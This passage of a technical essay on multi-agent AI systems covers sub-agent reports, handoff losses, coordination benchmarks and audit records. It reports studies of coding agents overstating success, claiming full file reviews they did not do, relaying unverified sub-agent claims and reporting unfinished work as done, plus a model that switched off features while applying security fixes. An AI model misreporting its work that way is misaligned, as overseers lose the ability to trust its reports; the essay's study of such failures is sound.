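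Forks might still write better reports than fresh sub-agents. A fork knows what the orchestrator already knows, so it can better judge what the orchestrator would find new. In the billing example, though, this would help only if sub-agent A noticed that using UTC was a decision.

### What a report selects

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared agents' accounts of their work with records of their actions. The accounts referred to about one action in eleven, whether the session had gone well or badly.

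Most of the other ten actions were probably not worth mentioning, since nobody needs to know every file an agent opened. More worryingly, the accounts were skewed toward the agent's original plan, and more so when the work had moved further from it. An agent usually abandons a plan because it has learned something. A report that describes the work as though the agent had followed the plan leaves out the change and the reason for it, which a later agent would need most.

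A finding can also be lost before the sub-agent starts writing its report. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) describes a diagnostic system that divides an investigation among several workers. Each worker keeps a limited amount of its conversation and drops older turns, so an early result may be gone by the time the worker reports. A useful result is also lost if the worker doesn't pass it to whatever writes the final verdict. The orchestrator can't distinguish either case from a worker that found nothing.

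One remedy is to specify what a report must contain. Lee and colleagues do this in RobotUse, where the main agent plans the next movement without seeing the sub-agent's earlier attempts. The table gives an invented example of a report on a failed attempt to pick up a cup.

| Part of the report | Invented example |
| :- | :- |
| Outcome | The cup is still on the table |
| Reason | A bowl blocked the gripper on its way down |
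| Current image | A new photo of the table |
| Relevant selections | A grasp on the cup's rim, from above |
| Revisions | Moved the grasp 20 mm to the left, then tilted the gripper |
| Unresolved issues | The bowl is still in the way |

If the main agent received only the outcome, it might order another attempt at the same grasp. The reason and the unresolved issue suggest moving the bowl first, and the revisions show which adjustments have already failed. This format probably preserves much more of the rationale than a free-form summary would, but the sub-agent still has to decide which selections are relevant. A similar form might have prompted sub-agent A to mention UTC, but only if A had thought of UTC as something it selected.

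The evidence for these fields is indirect because RobotUse compared delegation as a whole with a single agent. Delegation did about as well as the single agent and cost about $0.51 per attempt instead of $1.22, so the reports evidently kept enough of what the main agent needed. But Lee and colleagues didn't remove the fields one at a time, so the comparison can't show whether the reason mattered more than the photo.

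Reports also limit what RobotUse can learn. Between rounds of attempts, a separate model revises the playbook of lessons using only the main agent's record, not the sub-agents' local histories, so a lesson that no report mentions can't enter the playbook directly. Some lessons did reach the playbook, such as diagnosing a rejected grasp before trying it again. Success rose from 19 to 22 of 40 tasks over three revisions, a small gain on the same tasks that had prompted the changes.

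### What a report gets wrong

Omissions are easier to deal with than false statements because an orchestrator that notices a gap can ask about it. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 reports from real coding sessions against the record of what the agent had done, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%).

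In a separate set of 339 claims that agents admitted or corrected after users challenged them, 69% overstated the success of the work. In one case, an agent added code to create missing database tables and reported that this ensured the tables would exist. But the code discarded every database command because each one began with a comment, and the user got the same errors after restarting the server.

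These reports went to developers, who could object. Resolving a disputed claim took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and nearly 13 minutes of agent time. Reports to an orchestrator may be more or less accurate than these, but an orchestrator that simply accepts one will base its next brief on the report's claims without disputing them.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested delegation directly. They asked agents to review sets of files, such as the code of a billing service, and checked the transcripts to see which files the agents had read. The test was lenient, since reading a single distinctive line counted as covering a file. Each set would have fit in the model's context window.

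Agents left at least one file unread in 68% of 1,140 runs across twelve models. In 80% of those incomplete runs, the final response claimed a full review or didn't mention the unread files. The file sets were deliberately demanding, and simpler ones didn't reliably produce the problem, so these rates aren't necessarily typical of all agent work.

A further 1,200 runs either required or prohibited sub-agents. Requiring them raised the number of complete reviews for most of the six models, which supports the case for separate contexts. But among the delegated reviews that were still incomplete, 83% to 100% hid the gap, depending on the model. That share was higher with sub-agents than without for the Claude models, and close to 100% either way for the GPT models.

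The experiment doesn't show which agent failed to report the gap. A sub-agent may have told the orchestrator that it had read everything, or it may have reported skipping a file and the orchestrator left that out. The first possibility calls for better reports and the second for a better orchestrator. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's acknowledgement, in its system card for Claude Opus 5, that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". The comparison among incomplete reviews may also be skewed, because delegation completed more of the reviews and those that remained incomplete may have been the harder ones.

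Agents reported their findings to the user more reliably than they reported gaps in their coverage. The researchers had planted defects in the files, and when all the evidence for a defect had entered an agent's context, the final response included it 83% of the time. The agent probably failed to recognize some of the other 17%, so fewer than that were lost in reporting. This is consistent with how people usually write briefs. They ask the sub-agent to list problems but not to say where it didn't look, which the orchestrator also needs to know.

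A harness could check a report before the orchestrator reads it. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim in a report with the transcript. It scored 93% on a measure that weighs faithful and unfaithful reports equally, about 13 points higher than the same model when simply asked to find unfaithful claims. Such a check could run outside the orchestrator's context and pass on only the disputed claims. It would catch a false statement about a test but not a missing reason for a choice, because it checks only the claims a report makes.

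### Losses over several layers

A detail found at the bottom of Claude Code's three default layers has to survive three reports. If each report keeps the detail with probability 0.9, the chance that it arrives is

$$0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.729$$

or about 73%. One more retelling, to the user, brings it down to 66%. If the detail has to go up three layers and then back down three to another worker, as a more deeply nested version of the icon problem would require, the chance is $0.9^6$, or 53%.

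*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* measures these losses as the negative log of the probability that a detail survives, so they add up across handoffs. If a detail survives each handoff with probability 0.9, the loss is $-\ln 0.9 = 0.105$ per handoff, or 0.316 over three. An extra layer is worthwhile only if the shorter contexts prevent more loss than the layer adds.

The 0.9 is an invented figure, and the multiplication assumes independence, meaning that each layer has the same chance of keeping a detail, whatever the detail is and however it fared before. Real details vary in how likely they are to survive. Suppose half of them are obvious and survive each report 99% of the time, while the other half are obscure and survive 81% of the time. The average for one report is still 90%. After three reports, 97% of the obvious details remain but only 53% of the obscure ones. Overall, 75% of the details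 remain, slightly more than before, but almost all the losses are among obscure details like the use of UTC, which nobody marked as important.

One part of Sun and colleagues' experiment provides a rough check on the formula. They passed restrictions through one to four simulated handoffs and measured how many of five key elements survived. The last column shows the survival predicted from the first handoff, assuming the handoffs are independent.

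| Simulated handoffs | Elements kept | Predicted from the first handoff |
| -: | -: | -: |
| 1 | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 2 | 35.0% | 44.5% |
| 3 | 24.2% | 29.7% |
| 4 | 25.0% | 19.8% |

The second handoff did more damage than the formula predicts, and the fourth did none. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers also changed the format and wording between versions, and added pressure to deliver in the last two. The damage may have leveled off because whatever survives three retellings is easy to retell.

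Another exception to independence comes from chains where agents must work out the rules of a task and pass them on. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) reports that all six models tested showed a handoff loss, and that the loss follows "each model's own frontier". The title suggests that an agent that has only half understood a rule can't explain it properly, so the next agent starts from a weak explanation. This loss begins before the first report, so better summaries higher up can't repair it.

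Artifacts avoid much of this compounding if the sub-agent at the bottom saves its finding and the reason for it in a file, because each layer then has to pass on only the file's location. The location can get lost too, but an agent can copy it correctly without understanding the file's contents. The last report still has to give the orchestrator a reason to open the file.

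## When splitting the work helps and when it causes conflicts

Better briefs and reports can't prevent two sub-agents from making incompatible choices at the same time, as in the second Flappy Bird attempt. Yan gave examples of this but didn't say how often it happens. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured it by giving two coding agents different features to build in the same codebase.

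### Two features, two agents

CooperBench has 652 tasks based on 12 open-source libraries in Python, TypeScript, Go and Rust. In each task, two agents start from the same version of the code, and each receives only the description of its own feature. They work on separate machines, so neither can open the other's files, but they can message each other at any time. When they finish, the harness merges their changes, using a small model to resolve conflicts that are only about formatting, and then runs the tests for both features.

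The researchers showed that the features in each task are compatible by writing a joint solution that passes all the tests. But the features overlap. In one task, both agents have to change the process that saves images, one to make the images editable and the other to add backups.

For comparison, a single agent built both features. With GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, pairs succeeded on about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of the same model working alone. The gap was similarly large for MiniMax-M2 and smaller for Qwen3-Coder-30B and Qwen3-30B, which also did much worse alone. Khatua and colleagues saw no improvement when they raised the limit of 100 actions per agent, so running out of steps probably didn't cause the gap.

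These rates don't show how often well-divided work goes wrong. The researchers chose features that overlap, and their own separate solutions conflict in 77% of tasks. An orchestrator following Anthropic's advice would have given both features to one agent. The pairs also had no orchestrator to make shared decisions, although they could talk while they worked, unlike the sub-agents in Anthropic's 2025 research system. All five models date from 2025, and newer ones may well coordinate better.

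On 46 of the tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each extra agent adds its own feature, some of this drop would happen even without conflicts, because more features have to work. If two agents working independently both succeed 68.6% of the time, each succeeds about 83% of the time. At that rate, all three agents would succeed 57% of the time, and all four 47%. The measured rates are well below these, so the agents seem to have interfered with each other's work, though 46 tasks is a small sample.

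### Why talking didn't help

The agents spent up to 20% of their steps on messages. Messaging significantly reduced merge conflicts, where two agents have edited the same lines, for four of the five models. Pairs that began by sending a plan had conflicts in 29% of cases, compared with 52% for the other pairs. But about the same share of tasks passed the tests without messaging.

Khatua and colleagues explain this by distinguishing spatial coordination (who edits which lines) from semantic coordination (what the code should do). The agents were fairly good at spatial coordination. In one case they agreed on exact line ranges and kept to them, but never discussed what values their code should use, and the result failed. In the billing example, sub-agents A and B could have divided the files perfectly and still used two different clocks.

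The researchers read 50 failed runs to find the underlying causes.

| Cause | Share of failures | What went wrong |
| :- | -: | :- |
| Expectation | 42% | An agent knew what its partner was doing but worked as if the partner's code wouldn't exist |
| Commitment | 32% | An agent didn't do what it had promised |
| Communication | 26% | An agent didn't share information or answer a question |

Yan's first principle, sharing full transcripts, deals best with the last row. In the largest group of failures, the agent already had the information. One agent said it would call a function its partner was writing, and the partner said exactly where that function would go, but the first agent still worked as if it wouldn't be there. A longer record of the partner's work might not have helped. A single agent avoids the problem because it can tell whether it has written the other feature's code, so it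 doesn't have to guess.

Broken commitments were hard to catch because the agents couldn't see each other's files. One agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported it as done. Its partner relied on that claim, but the merged code didn't contain the check. Sub-agents that share a working directory, as they do by default in Claude Code, could open the file to verify such a claim, but they could also overwrite each other's edits.

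Successful pairs of agents tended to make promises specific enough to check, such as dividing a file by line number, and to confirm them on both sides. Khatua and colleagues suggest making this routine, for example by having agents paste the first line of a function, which lists its inputs, instead of describing the function. Rewriting the prompts helped only slightly.

### An earlier count of failures

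In 2025, Cemri and colleagues published the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which many later papers use to classify failures in teams of agents. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), MAST covers 1,642 transcripts from seven frameworks and sorts 14 kinds of failure into three groups: system design, misalignment between agents, and verification of the result.

A chart of the taxonomy in *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) puts misalignment between agents at 32.3% of failures. This category includes drifting from the assigned task (7.4%) and proceeding without asking about something unclear (6.8%), both of which an agent can do alone, so 32.3% isn't the share of failures caused by incompatible decisions. Withholding information accounts for only 0.8%, and ignoring another agent's input for 1.9%. A count of failures within teams also can't show whether a single agent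 would have done better.

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) comes closest to updating MAST, with a new taxonomy for agents that hold private information. It points out that Cemri and colleagues studied agents sharing an orchestrator and a workspace, and that three of the MAST failures, including loss of the conversation history, don't arise when each agent has its own context. The MAST percentages are therefore a poor guide to isolated sub-agents, though the vocabulary is still useful.

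### Five arrangements compared

A fair comparison of one agent with several has to keep the models and tools the same. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, did this for 260 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement. They used GPT-5 and its mini and nano versions, Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5. Besides the single agent, they tested four kinds of team:

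- Independent agents work separately, and a final step joins their answers without comparing them.
- A centralized team has an orchestrator that directs sub-agents and checks their results.
- A decentralized team debates until it reaches a consensus.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator, but its sub-agents can also message each other.

The centralized team is the closest to the products described so far. The table shows how the success rates of the centralized team and the independent agents changed relative to the single agent's.

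| Benchmark | Kind of work | Single agent | Centralized | Independent |
| :- | :- | -: | -: | -: |
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Web research | 31.8% | 0% | −35% |
| Workbench | Office tasks | 62.9% | −1% | −11% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported software issues | 52.2% | −3% | −15% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line jobs | 34.4% | −19% | +2% |
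| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50% | −70% |

The financial questions were easy to split. One sub-agent could look into regulation and news, another into company filings and a third into operations, and none needed the others' findings to start. In PlanCraft, each step depends on the one before. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the diorite onto the crafting grid and crafted the wall. In a centralized team, one agent looked up the recipe, another checked an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third did the crafting. The team divided the task by type of work, which Anthropic advises against, and the task was too small to need splitting.

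The web research result is the hardest to reconcile with Anthropic's advice, which recommends dividing search work. On BrowseComp-Plus, using an orchestrator brought no gain, and the best team, whose agents debated, gained 9%. Anthropic's 90.2% gain came from different questions and from newer models than some of those tested here, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. But they suggest that the size of the team's budget matters a great deal.

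Teams did better on software issues than CooperBench would suggest. The centralized team solved 50.6% of issues and the single agent solved 52.2%, a negligible difference given that each combination covered only 20 issues. Conflicts are probably less common when an orchestrator can decide how to divide an issue than when a benchmark assigns overlapping features on purpose.

Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tend to hurt once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks, because there is less left to gain and coordination still adds overhead. This finding held up best in their statistical checks. Anthropic's later BrowseComp scores don't fit it, since teams gained three to five points over single agents that already scored above 83%. Those teams may have used more tokens, though, so the threshold could still hold under a fixed token budget.

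The paper reports that every arrangement had the same total reasoning budget, about 4,800 tokens per attempt. The single agent spread it over about 7 turns, or 670 tokens per turn, and the centralized team over about 28 turns, or 170 tokens per turn. Having fewer tokens per turn may help explain why the team did badly at planning.

The budgets may not have been fully equal. The paper also reports success per token, which was about three times higher for the single agent than for the centralized team, although their overall success rates were nearly the same. Taken at face value, this means the team used about three times as many tokens. The extra tokens may fall outside the matched budget, in messages and tool results for instance. If they don't, some of the 81% gain in finance came from using more tokens.

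### What "17.2 times" measures

Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, while a centralized team limits this to 4.4 times. These figures can't be ratios of a team's failure rate to a single agent's. The single agent failed on 53.4% of attempts, so even a team that failed every time would fail only $1/0.534$, or about 1.9, times as often.

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) derives a more general limit. If an uncorrected error by any of $n$ independent agents makes the work fail, the team can fail at most $n$ times as often as one agent. Kim and colleagues' main comparison used teams of up to four agents.

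The paper defines two different measures. The first compares how often tasks fail:

$$A^{\text{task}} = \frac{1 - P_{\text{team}}}{1 - P_{\text{single}}}$$

Here $P$ is the share of tasks completed. Across all benchmarks, $P$ was 46.6% for the single agent, 37.0% for independent agents and 46.3% for the centralized team. Dividing each team's share of tasks not completed by the single agent's gives $0.630/0.534 = 1.18$ for the independent agents and $0.537/0.534 = 1.01$ for the centralized team. The paper reports a range of about 1.1 to 1.3 for this measure.

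The 17.2 and 4.4 figures estimate, from the tokens in the transcripts, how much extra work results from coordination failures. This measure of waste was a poor predictor of success, with no significant effect once the researchers accounted for the other coordination measures (p = 0.66). The ordinary success rates are better evidence that an orchestrator's checks are worth having.

The researchers also measured "coordination failures", such as misunderstood messages and conflicting task assignments, which are closer to the dispute between Yan and Anthropic. The rate was 1.8% for centralized teams, 3.2% for debating teams and 12.4% for hybrid ones. The low rate for centralized teams is less reassuring than it looks, because the measure leaves out conflicts between agents that don't communicate. Independent agents therefore have a rate of 0%. If one agent stored dates in UTC and another printed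 them in local time, and neither told the other, the mismatch wouldn't count as a coordination failure.

Centralized teams also lost track of earlier facts less often, at a rate of 8.3% compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for the single-agent baseline. Yan would expect the opposite, since a single agent has the whole history. Perhaps an orchestrator rechecks the facts because it has to combine several reports, while a single agent continues without rechecking them.

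### One budget for one agent or several

Anthropic's 90.2% gain could have come from dividing the work or just from spending more tokens. Testing the single-agent and multi-agent systems with the same token budget helps distinguish these explanations. *ToMAS* (2026) reviews several earlier studies and concludes that the simpler design generally performs better when cost and computation are equal.

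In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) equalized thinking tokens between single-agent and multi-agent systems. These are the tokens a model uses for intermediate reasoning, excluding the prompt and the final answer. They tested Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro on questions that take several linked steps. To answer the invented example "Which river runs through the birthplace of the architect of this museum?", a model has to identify the architect before it can look for the birthplace.

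The single agent got the whole budget for one call, while the agents in each team shared it. The table shows average accuracy across all four models and both sets of questions at the two smallest budgets.

| Arrangement | 100 thinking tokens | 500 thinking tokens |
| :- | -: | -: |
| Single agent | 29.0% | 39.0% |
| Steps in sequence, each by a new worker | 36.4% | 37.6% |
| Subtasks in parallel | 32.2% | 34.2% |
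| Different roles in parallel | 36.3% | 36.5% |
| Debate | 37.0% | 38.0% |

The teams did better than the single agent with 100 tokens, but Tran and Kiela discount that result because neither side can reason usefully with so few. At every larger budget, the single agent was either the best or statistically indistinguishable from the best. At 500 tokens, it led debate by only one point, but it led parallel subtasks, the arrangement most like an orchestrator with isolated sub-agents, by nearly five.

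Among the exceptions, Gemini 2.5 Pro with a 500-token budget answered 60% of one set of questions correctly as a single agent and 66% when several agents worked in sequence or debated. Tran and Kiela found that a single call to Gemini tends to produce much less visible reasoning than the budget allows, while several calls produce more in total, so setups with the same limit didn't necessarily use the same number of tokens. A prompt that asked the single agent to analyze the question for longer mostly helped the Gemini models, which fits this explanation.

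### Why one context should win, and when it might not

Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical argument. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ the full context that a single agent has, and $M$ a message that one agent writes from $C$ for another. Mutual information, written $I$, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Since $M$ comes entirely from $C$, it can't contain anything about the answer that $C$ doesn't:

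$$I(Y;C) \geq I(Y;M)$$

It follows that the lowest achievable error rate with the full context, $P_e(C)$, is no higher than the lowest with the message:

$$P_e(C) \leq P_e(M)$$

This is because an agent that has $C$ could write $M$ for itself and then do whatever the second agent would have done. Its error rate would be the same, and it might find something better to do.

This shows what an ideal reader could achieve, but real models don't use long contexts ideally. Tran and Kiela represent this with a degraded context $\tilde{C}$, which is what the model effectively gets from $C$ after noise and length interfere. $\tilde{C}$ isn't necessarily more informative than the message $M$. If the worker that wrote $M$ removed the noise and kept the clue, $M$ can be the better starting point. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* measures this same trade-off.

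Their questions were short and the single agent answered in one call, so separate context windows had little clutter to remove. A coding or research session that runs for hours accumulates much more. The result is therefore strong evidence against dividing a line of reasoning among agents, but weaker evidence against having each agent read part of a large body of material.

The inequality also assumes that some agent could have $C$. When the reading is too long for any one context window, a single agent has to compact its history, so both designs lose information. It is then a weak objection that a multi-agent system won only by using more tokens, because it is designed to use more tokens than one window can hold.

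Thinking tokens are also only part of the cost. Tran and Kiela's budget doesn't count the history that an agent resends to the model at every step, which is where delegation saved money in RobotUse. Delegation could therefore do better in a comparison at equal cost, even where it doesn't at equal thinking tokens.

### Thousands of agents, one emulator

In November 2026, Amazon released AWS Emulator, which imitates more than 200 services of its cloud platform, AWS, on a developer's own computer. Programmers and coding agents can use it to test software without an AWS account. Goldberg (2026), in *How we built the agents that built AWS Emulator*, reports that thousands of autonomous agents wrote all the code and that nobody on the team wrote or reviewed any of it, although CooperBench might suggest that so many agents could never write one program together. The project had 29,684 commits (saved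 sets of changes) in its first three weeks, or about one a minute, according to Willison (2026).

Goldberg got the idea from an experiment at Anthropic, in which a team of agents running Claude Opus 4.6 built a C compiler, a program that translates code in the C language into instructions a computer can run. Goldberg concluded that agents can work without supervision if they have a precise specification and an existing version to compare with. AWS had both. It publishes a formal description of each service's operations, inputs, outputs and errors, and the real services are available to test against. Goldberg gave Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, a prompt with three steps:

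1. Write tests that use AWS through its command-line tool.
2. Correct the tests until they pass against the real AWS.
3. Build a version that runs in the computer's memory and passes the same tests.

*AWS Emulator and the engineer's job when agents write the code* (Sivasubramanian, 2026) gives an example from SQS, a service that passes messages between programs. When one program receives a message, SQS hides it from other readers for a set time. An agent writes a test for this behavior and runs it against the real service. If the test fails, the agent has misunderstood SQS and must correct the test. Once the test passes, it records how SQS behaves, so if the emulator then fails it, the emulator is wrong.

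Kiro produced a passable SQS in about 15 minutes and rough versions of the other services over a weekend. Turning these into a reliable product took much longer, and Goldberg says most of that effort went into guardrails for the agents. The emulator still isn't a complete copy of AWS. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Emulator for Local Testing of 200+ Services by Coding Agents* (2026) mentions documented limits in its handling of permissions and regions, and in its use of memory for storage.

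The method removes most of the need for agents to agree with each other. In CooperBench, two agents had to agree on what values to use. In the emulator, AWS made those decisions years ago, and any agent can look one up by running a test. A thousand agents form 499,500 pairs, any of which could disagree, but checking each agent's work against the same reference takes only a thousand comparisons. The services are also fairly separate, and they communicate through interfaces that AWS has already fixed.

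This partly answers Yan. Many agents can write at once if the decisions they share are made before they start and recorded in a form they can check. But Chacón Sartori found that two agents did worse than one even with a full written specification. A test is stronger than a written rule because an agent may never notice that it has misread a rule, but it finds out immediately when it fails a test.

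### Other projects with something to copy

Willison describes a similar case in Bun, a program for running JavaScript. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, used parallel agents to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. The agents ran on an early version of the model that Anthropic later released as Claude Mythos and Fable, and the work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. The new code has more than a million lines, far too many for anyone to review properly.

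Bun's tests were written in TypeScript, so the same tests could check both the Zig version and the Rust one. They contain about a million assertions about what Bun should do in specific cases. The agents also had the Zig code to follow, which settled most questions of structure. When something went wrong, Sumner corrected the process that produced the code instead of the code itself, so that the other agents wouldn't repeat the mistake. Claude Code has used the Rust version since June 2026, and hardly anyone noticed the change.

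An earlier project had a specification but a weaker check. In January 2026, the coding-tool company Cursor had hundreds of agents build a web browser called FastRender. Planners created tasks, workers carried them out, and a judge decided after each cycle whether the project was finished. Willison notes that the agents had official web standards in the project's files. They wrote over a million lines of code in about a week, but when Cursor announced the browser, its automated checks were failing and it had no build instructions. Cursor fixed both problems within days, and Willison could then load real pages, which were readable but had obvious glitches.

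These projects refute the claim that parallel writers inevitably produce incompatible work, though they are successes that someone chose to publicize. None of them also gave the same job to a single agent for comparison, so they can't show that dividing the work produced better code than one long thread would have.

Marc Brooker, an engineer at AWS, goes further in *Agentic software development hypothesis* (2026), where he proposes that any coding task with a complete specification will become trivial. If he is right, the hard part will be writing the specification, and few new products start with one. In the billing example, no existing service had the right deadline for customers in Auckland, so there was nothing to test the new service against.

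### Software with nothing to copy

Spawn, an online game that players can change by describing what they want, is a harder case because it has no original to imitate. Willison reports that a swarm of agents develops it autonomously, using Claude Fable 5 and later 5.1 and spending more than $3 million a month on tokens. The agents change the live game and release new versions every hour. About 60% of their work starts with an error, a bug report, an oddity in the logs or a feature request.

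Players' experience shows whether Spawn's changes work, as comparison with the real AWS does for the emulator, but mistakes reach players before anyone finds them. Spawn can tolerate this because it is a game and its agents can undo a broken change in 30 seconds. Willison had trouble imagining the same approach where mistakes do more harm. If a billing service were run this way, its operators would learn about the late-fee problem from customer complaints.

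Work can also pass a check without being what people want. When Spawn's developers had GPT-6 Astra apply the fixes from a security review, it turned off the insecure features. Each was marked to come back after the fixes, but in the meantime nothing worked. A test for security holes would have passed, so the developers also needed tests for whether the game still ran.

Teams without a reference version can still turn individual decisions into checks. The programmer Geoffrey Huntley, whom Willison quotes, wants every agent to record errors through one library. Putting that instruction in a shared file doesn't guarantee it, because agents gradually stop following it, so Huntley wrote a program that inspects each change before it is saved. If the change bypasses the library, the program rejects it and shows the agent what to use instead. The orchestrator doesn't have to remember the rule or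 include it in a brief, because an agent that doesn't know the rule learns it when the program rejects its change.

Anthropic relies on many such checks. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team lists automatic style rules, tests, programs that feed software unusual inputs, and automated reviews. He warns that without them the code can become hard to maintain. By September 2026, Anthropic was merging over 30,000 changes a day into its own code, up from about 2,500 in May.

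A check of this kind could have caught the late fee by rejecting any code that prints a deadline without naming its time zone. But someone would first have had to realize that time zones were a shared decision, and the orchestrator didn't. Each check makes up for missing context on one point, and is usually added after something has gone wrong there.

Tests also don't check how a program achieves its results. The ten implementations of a button that Cognition's staff found could all have passed. A test that expects a deadline of 23:59 UTC will stop a later agent from changing it by accident, but it doesn't record why that time was chosen. If the company later wants deadlines in local time, the agent making the change can't tell whether 23:59 UTC is a legal requirement or a habit copied from an old table.

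The programmer Armin Ronacher, also quoted by Willison, thinks human teams used to pass on such reasons almost as a side effect of working slowly. A programmer changing a colleague's code had to read it and ask questions, and both learned whether they still understood the system the same way. Agents that can rely on tests have less need to ask questions.

A smaller project also recorded the reasons for its changes. robotocore's *The making of* (2026) describes an unofficial AWS emulator from March 2026 that five parallel agents helped build. By the third day, it had 20,974 passing tests, and its developers had started logging every human prompt and the AI's reasoning behind every code change. The tests let the agents work without consulting each other, and anyone who later wonders about a choice can check the log.

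## Whether a sub-agent's reasons can be recovered afterwards

Few projects log the reasoning behind every change. At the company with the billing service, an engineer who wants to know why sub-agent A stored due dates in UTC has only the records the agents left. The sub-agent may have written its reason in a transcript that the orchestrator never saw or that nobody kept. It may also never have written the reason down.

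Context isolation causes only the gap in the orchestrator's context. It doesn't delete anything, and a single agent that used UTC out of habit would also leave no record of why. How much an investigator can recover depends on which records the harness keeps and how far they can trust what a model writes about its own choices.

### What Claude Code keeps

Claude Code stores each sub-agent's transcript in its own file, named after the agent's ID, in a folder for the session. Compacting the main conversation doesn't change these files. If a sub-agent's own context is compacted, its transcript marks where. An engineer can therefore check whether compaction happened between when an agent read a document and when it made a choice based on it.

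An engineer can also trace A's work back to the exact brief A received. In Anthropic's developer kit, every message from a sub-agent has a `parent_tool_use_id` field, which identifies the tool call that started the sub-agent. In the TypeScript version, each message also carries an ID for the agent itself, which stays the same if someone resumes the agent later.

Claude Code deletes transcripts after 30 days unless someone changes the setting, which can be too soon to recover a sub-agent's reasons. In the billing example, A had finished its code by the time the invoice went out on 2 March. The customer did not incur the late fee until paying on 2 April, when A's transcript was already more than 30 days old. Claude Code may have deleted it before anyone knew there was a problem. A company that gives its customers 30 days to pay needs to keep transcripts for longer than that.

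If the transcript still exists, the engineer can also question A. For most sub-agents, the harness gives the orchestrator an agent ID when the sub-agent finishes, and a message to that ID resumes the sub-agent with its earlier tool calls, results and reasoning. This works only within the original session, so the engineer has to reopen it first. A resumed sub-agent continues under the same ID, so it is sensible to copy the transcript before asking anything.

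The built-in Explore and Plan agents return no ID, and nobody can resume them. If an Explore agent had left the old refunds table out of its report, the engineer couldn't ask it why and would have to look for the answer in the record or run the search again.

A stored transcript may not contain everything the model wrote before it acted. Anthropic says the history a resumed sub-agent retains includes "reasoning", but doesn't specify whether this is the full text or a summary. OpenAI's older and newer guides differ in how much developers can read. Engineers need to know which kind of record a product keeps before they can treat a missing reason as proof that the agent had none.

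### Linking records from different programs

Agents often work through several programs, each with its own log. Many companies combine these logs with OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring software. It records each operation as a "span", which can point to the parent span that started it. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define separate spans for creating an agent, invoking an agent, running a workflow and executing a tool. The orchestrator's span can therefore be the parent of A's span. The conventions still have "Development" status, so products may implement them differently. According to the monitoring company Honeycomb, Claude Code can send data in this format, including the conversation's ID, the model and the name of each tool.

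Parent links show which operation led to which, but they don't always show which job an action belonged to. Suppose an agent works on billing and refunds at the same time, using one database account, and the database log shows six queries from that account. If nothing in the log identifies the job, an engineer can't tell from it which queries were for billing and which were for refunds.

*Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) proves this for any log that records events and their causal links but not the delegation behind them. The two assignments in the paper's worked example are identical, although they are supposed to differ, but the proof needs only some pair that differs. A session ID doesn't solve the problem, because retries can spread one job over several sessions and sub-agents may run in their own sessions.

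Mishra and Sharad propose attaching a lasting delegation ID to every event as it happens and recording which delegation created which. The system also needs a way to distinguish an action that nobody delegated from one whose record is missing. They say explicitly that this recovers what an agent did under each delegation, but not what it intended.

### Three investigations of the late fee

Suppose the engineer first has only the orchestrator's transcript. It contains the user's request, both briefs and both reports. None of them mentions time zones, so the engineer can conclude that the orchestrator didn't drop an instruction about them. The code shows that A used UTC and B used local time. But the transcript doesn't show whether A had a reason for using UTC, or whether either agent knew what the other was doing.

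The engineer can learn much more by also reading the transcripts of A and B. They show that A opened the payment table, which uses UTC, shortly before writing the line, and that B never opened A's file and tested its work with a customer in Reykjavik. If A wrote that it was matching the payment table, the engineer can find that sentence too. Recording both sides of the handoff also allows the kind of audit that Srivastava and colleagues ran on missing field names.

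For the third investigation, suppose the company had also required each agent to keep a decision log, with a short entry for every choice that other code might depend on. An invented entry for A could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
| :- | :- |
| Agent and step | Sub-agent A, step 14 |
| Choice | Due dates are stored as 23:59 UTC |
| Alternative | End of day in the customer's time zone |
| Reason | Matches the times in the payment table |
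| Source | The table's definition, opened at step 11 |
| Affects | Any code that prints a due date or compares one with a payment |

The next table shows how much each set of records would tell the engineer.

| Question | Orchestrator's transcript | With A's and B's transcripts | With a decision log as well |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Did the briefs specify a time zone? | No | No | No |
| Had A seen the UTC times in the payment table? | Unknown | Yes | Yes |
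| Had B seen A's choice? | Unknown | No | No |
| Did A consider local time? | Unknown | Only clear if A wrote about it | Yes, and A rejected it |
| What reason did A give? | None in its report | Whatever it wrote while working | To match the payment table |
| Was that the real cause? | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

A wrote the log before anyone complained, so the late fee can't have influenced the explanation. The last field might even have prevented the bug if B had read the log before printing a date.

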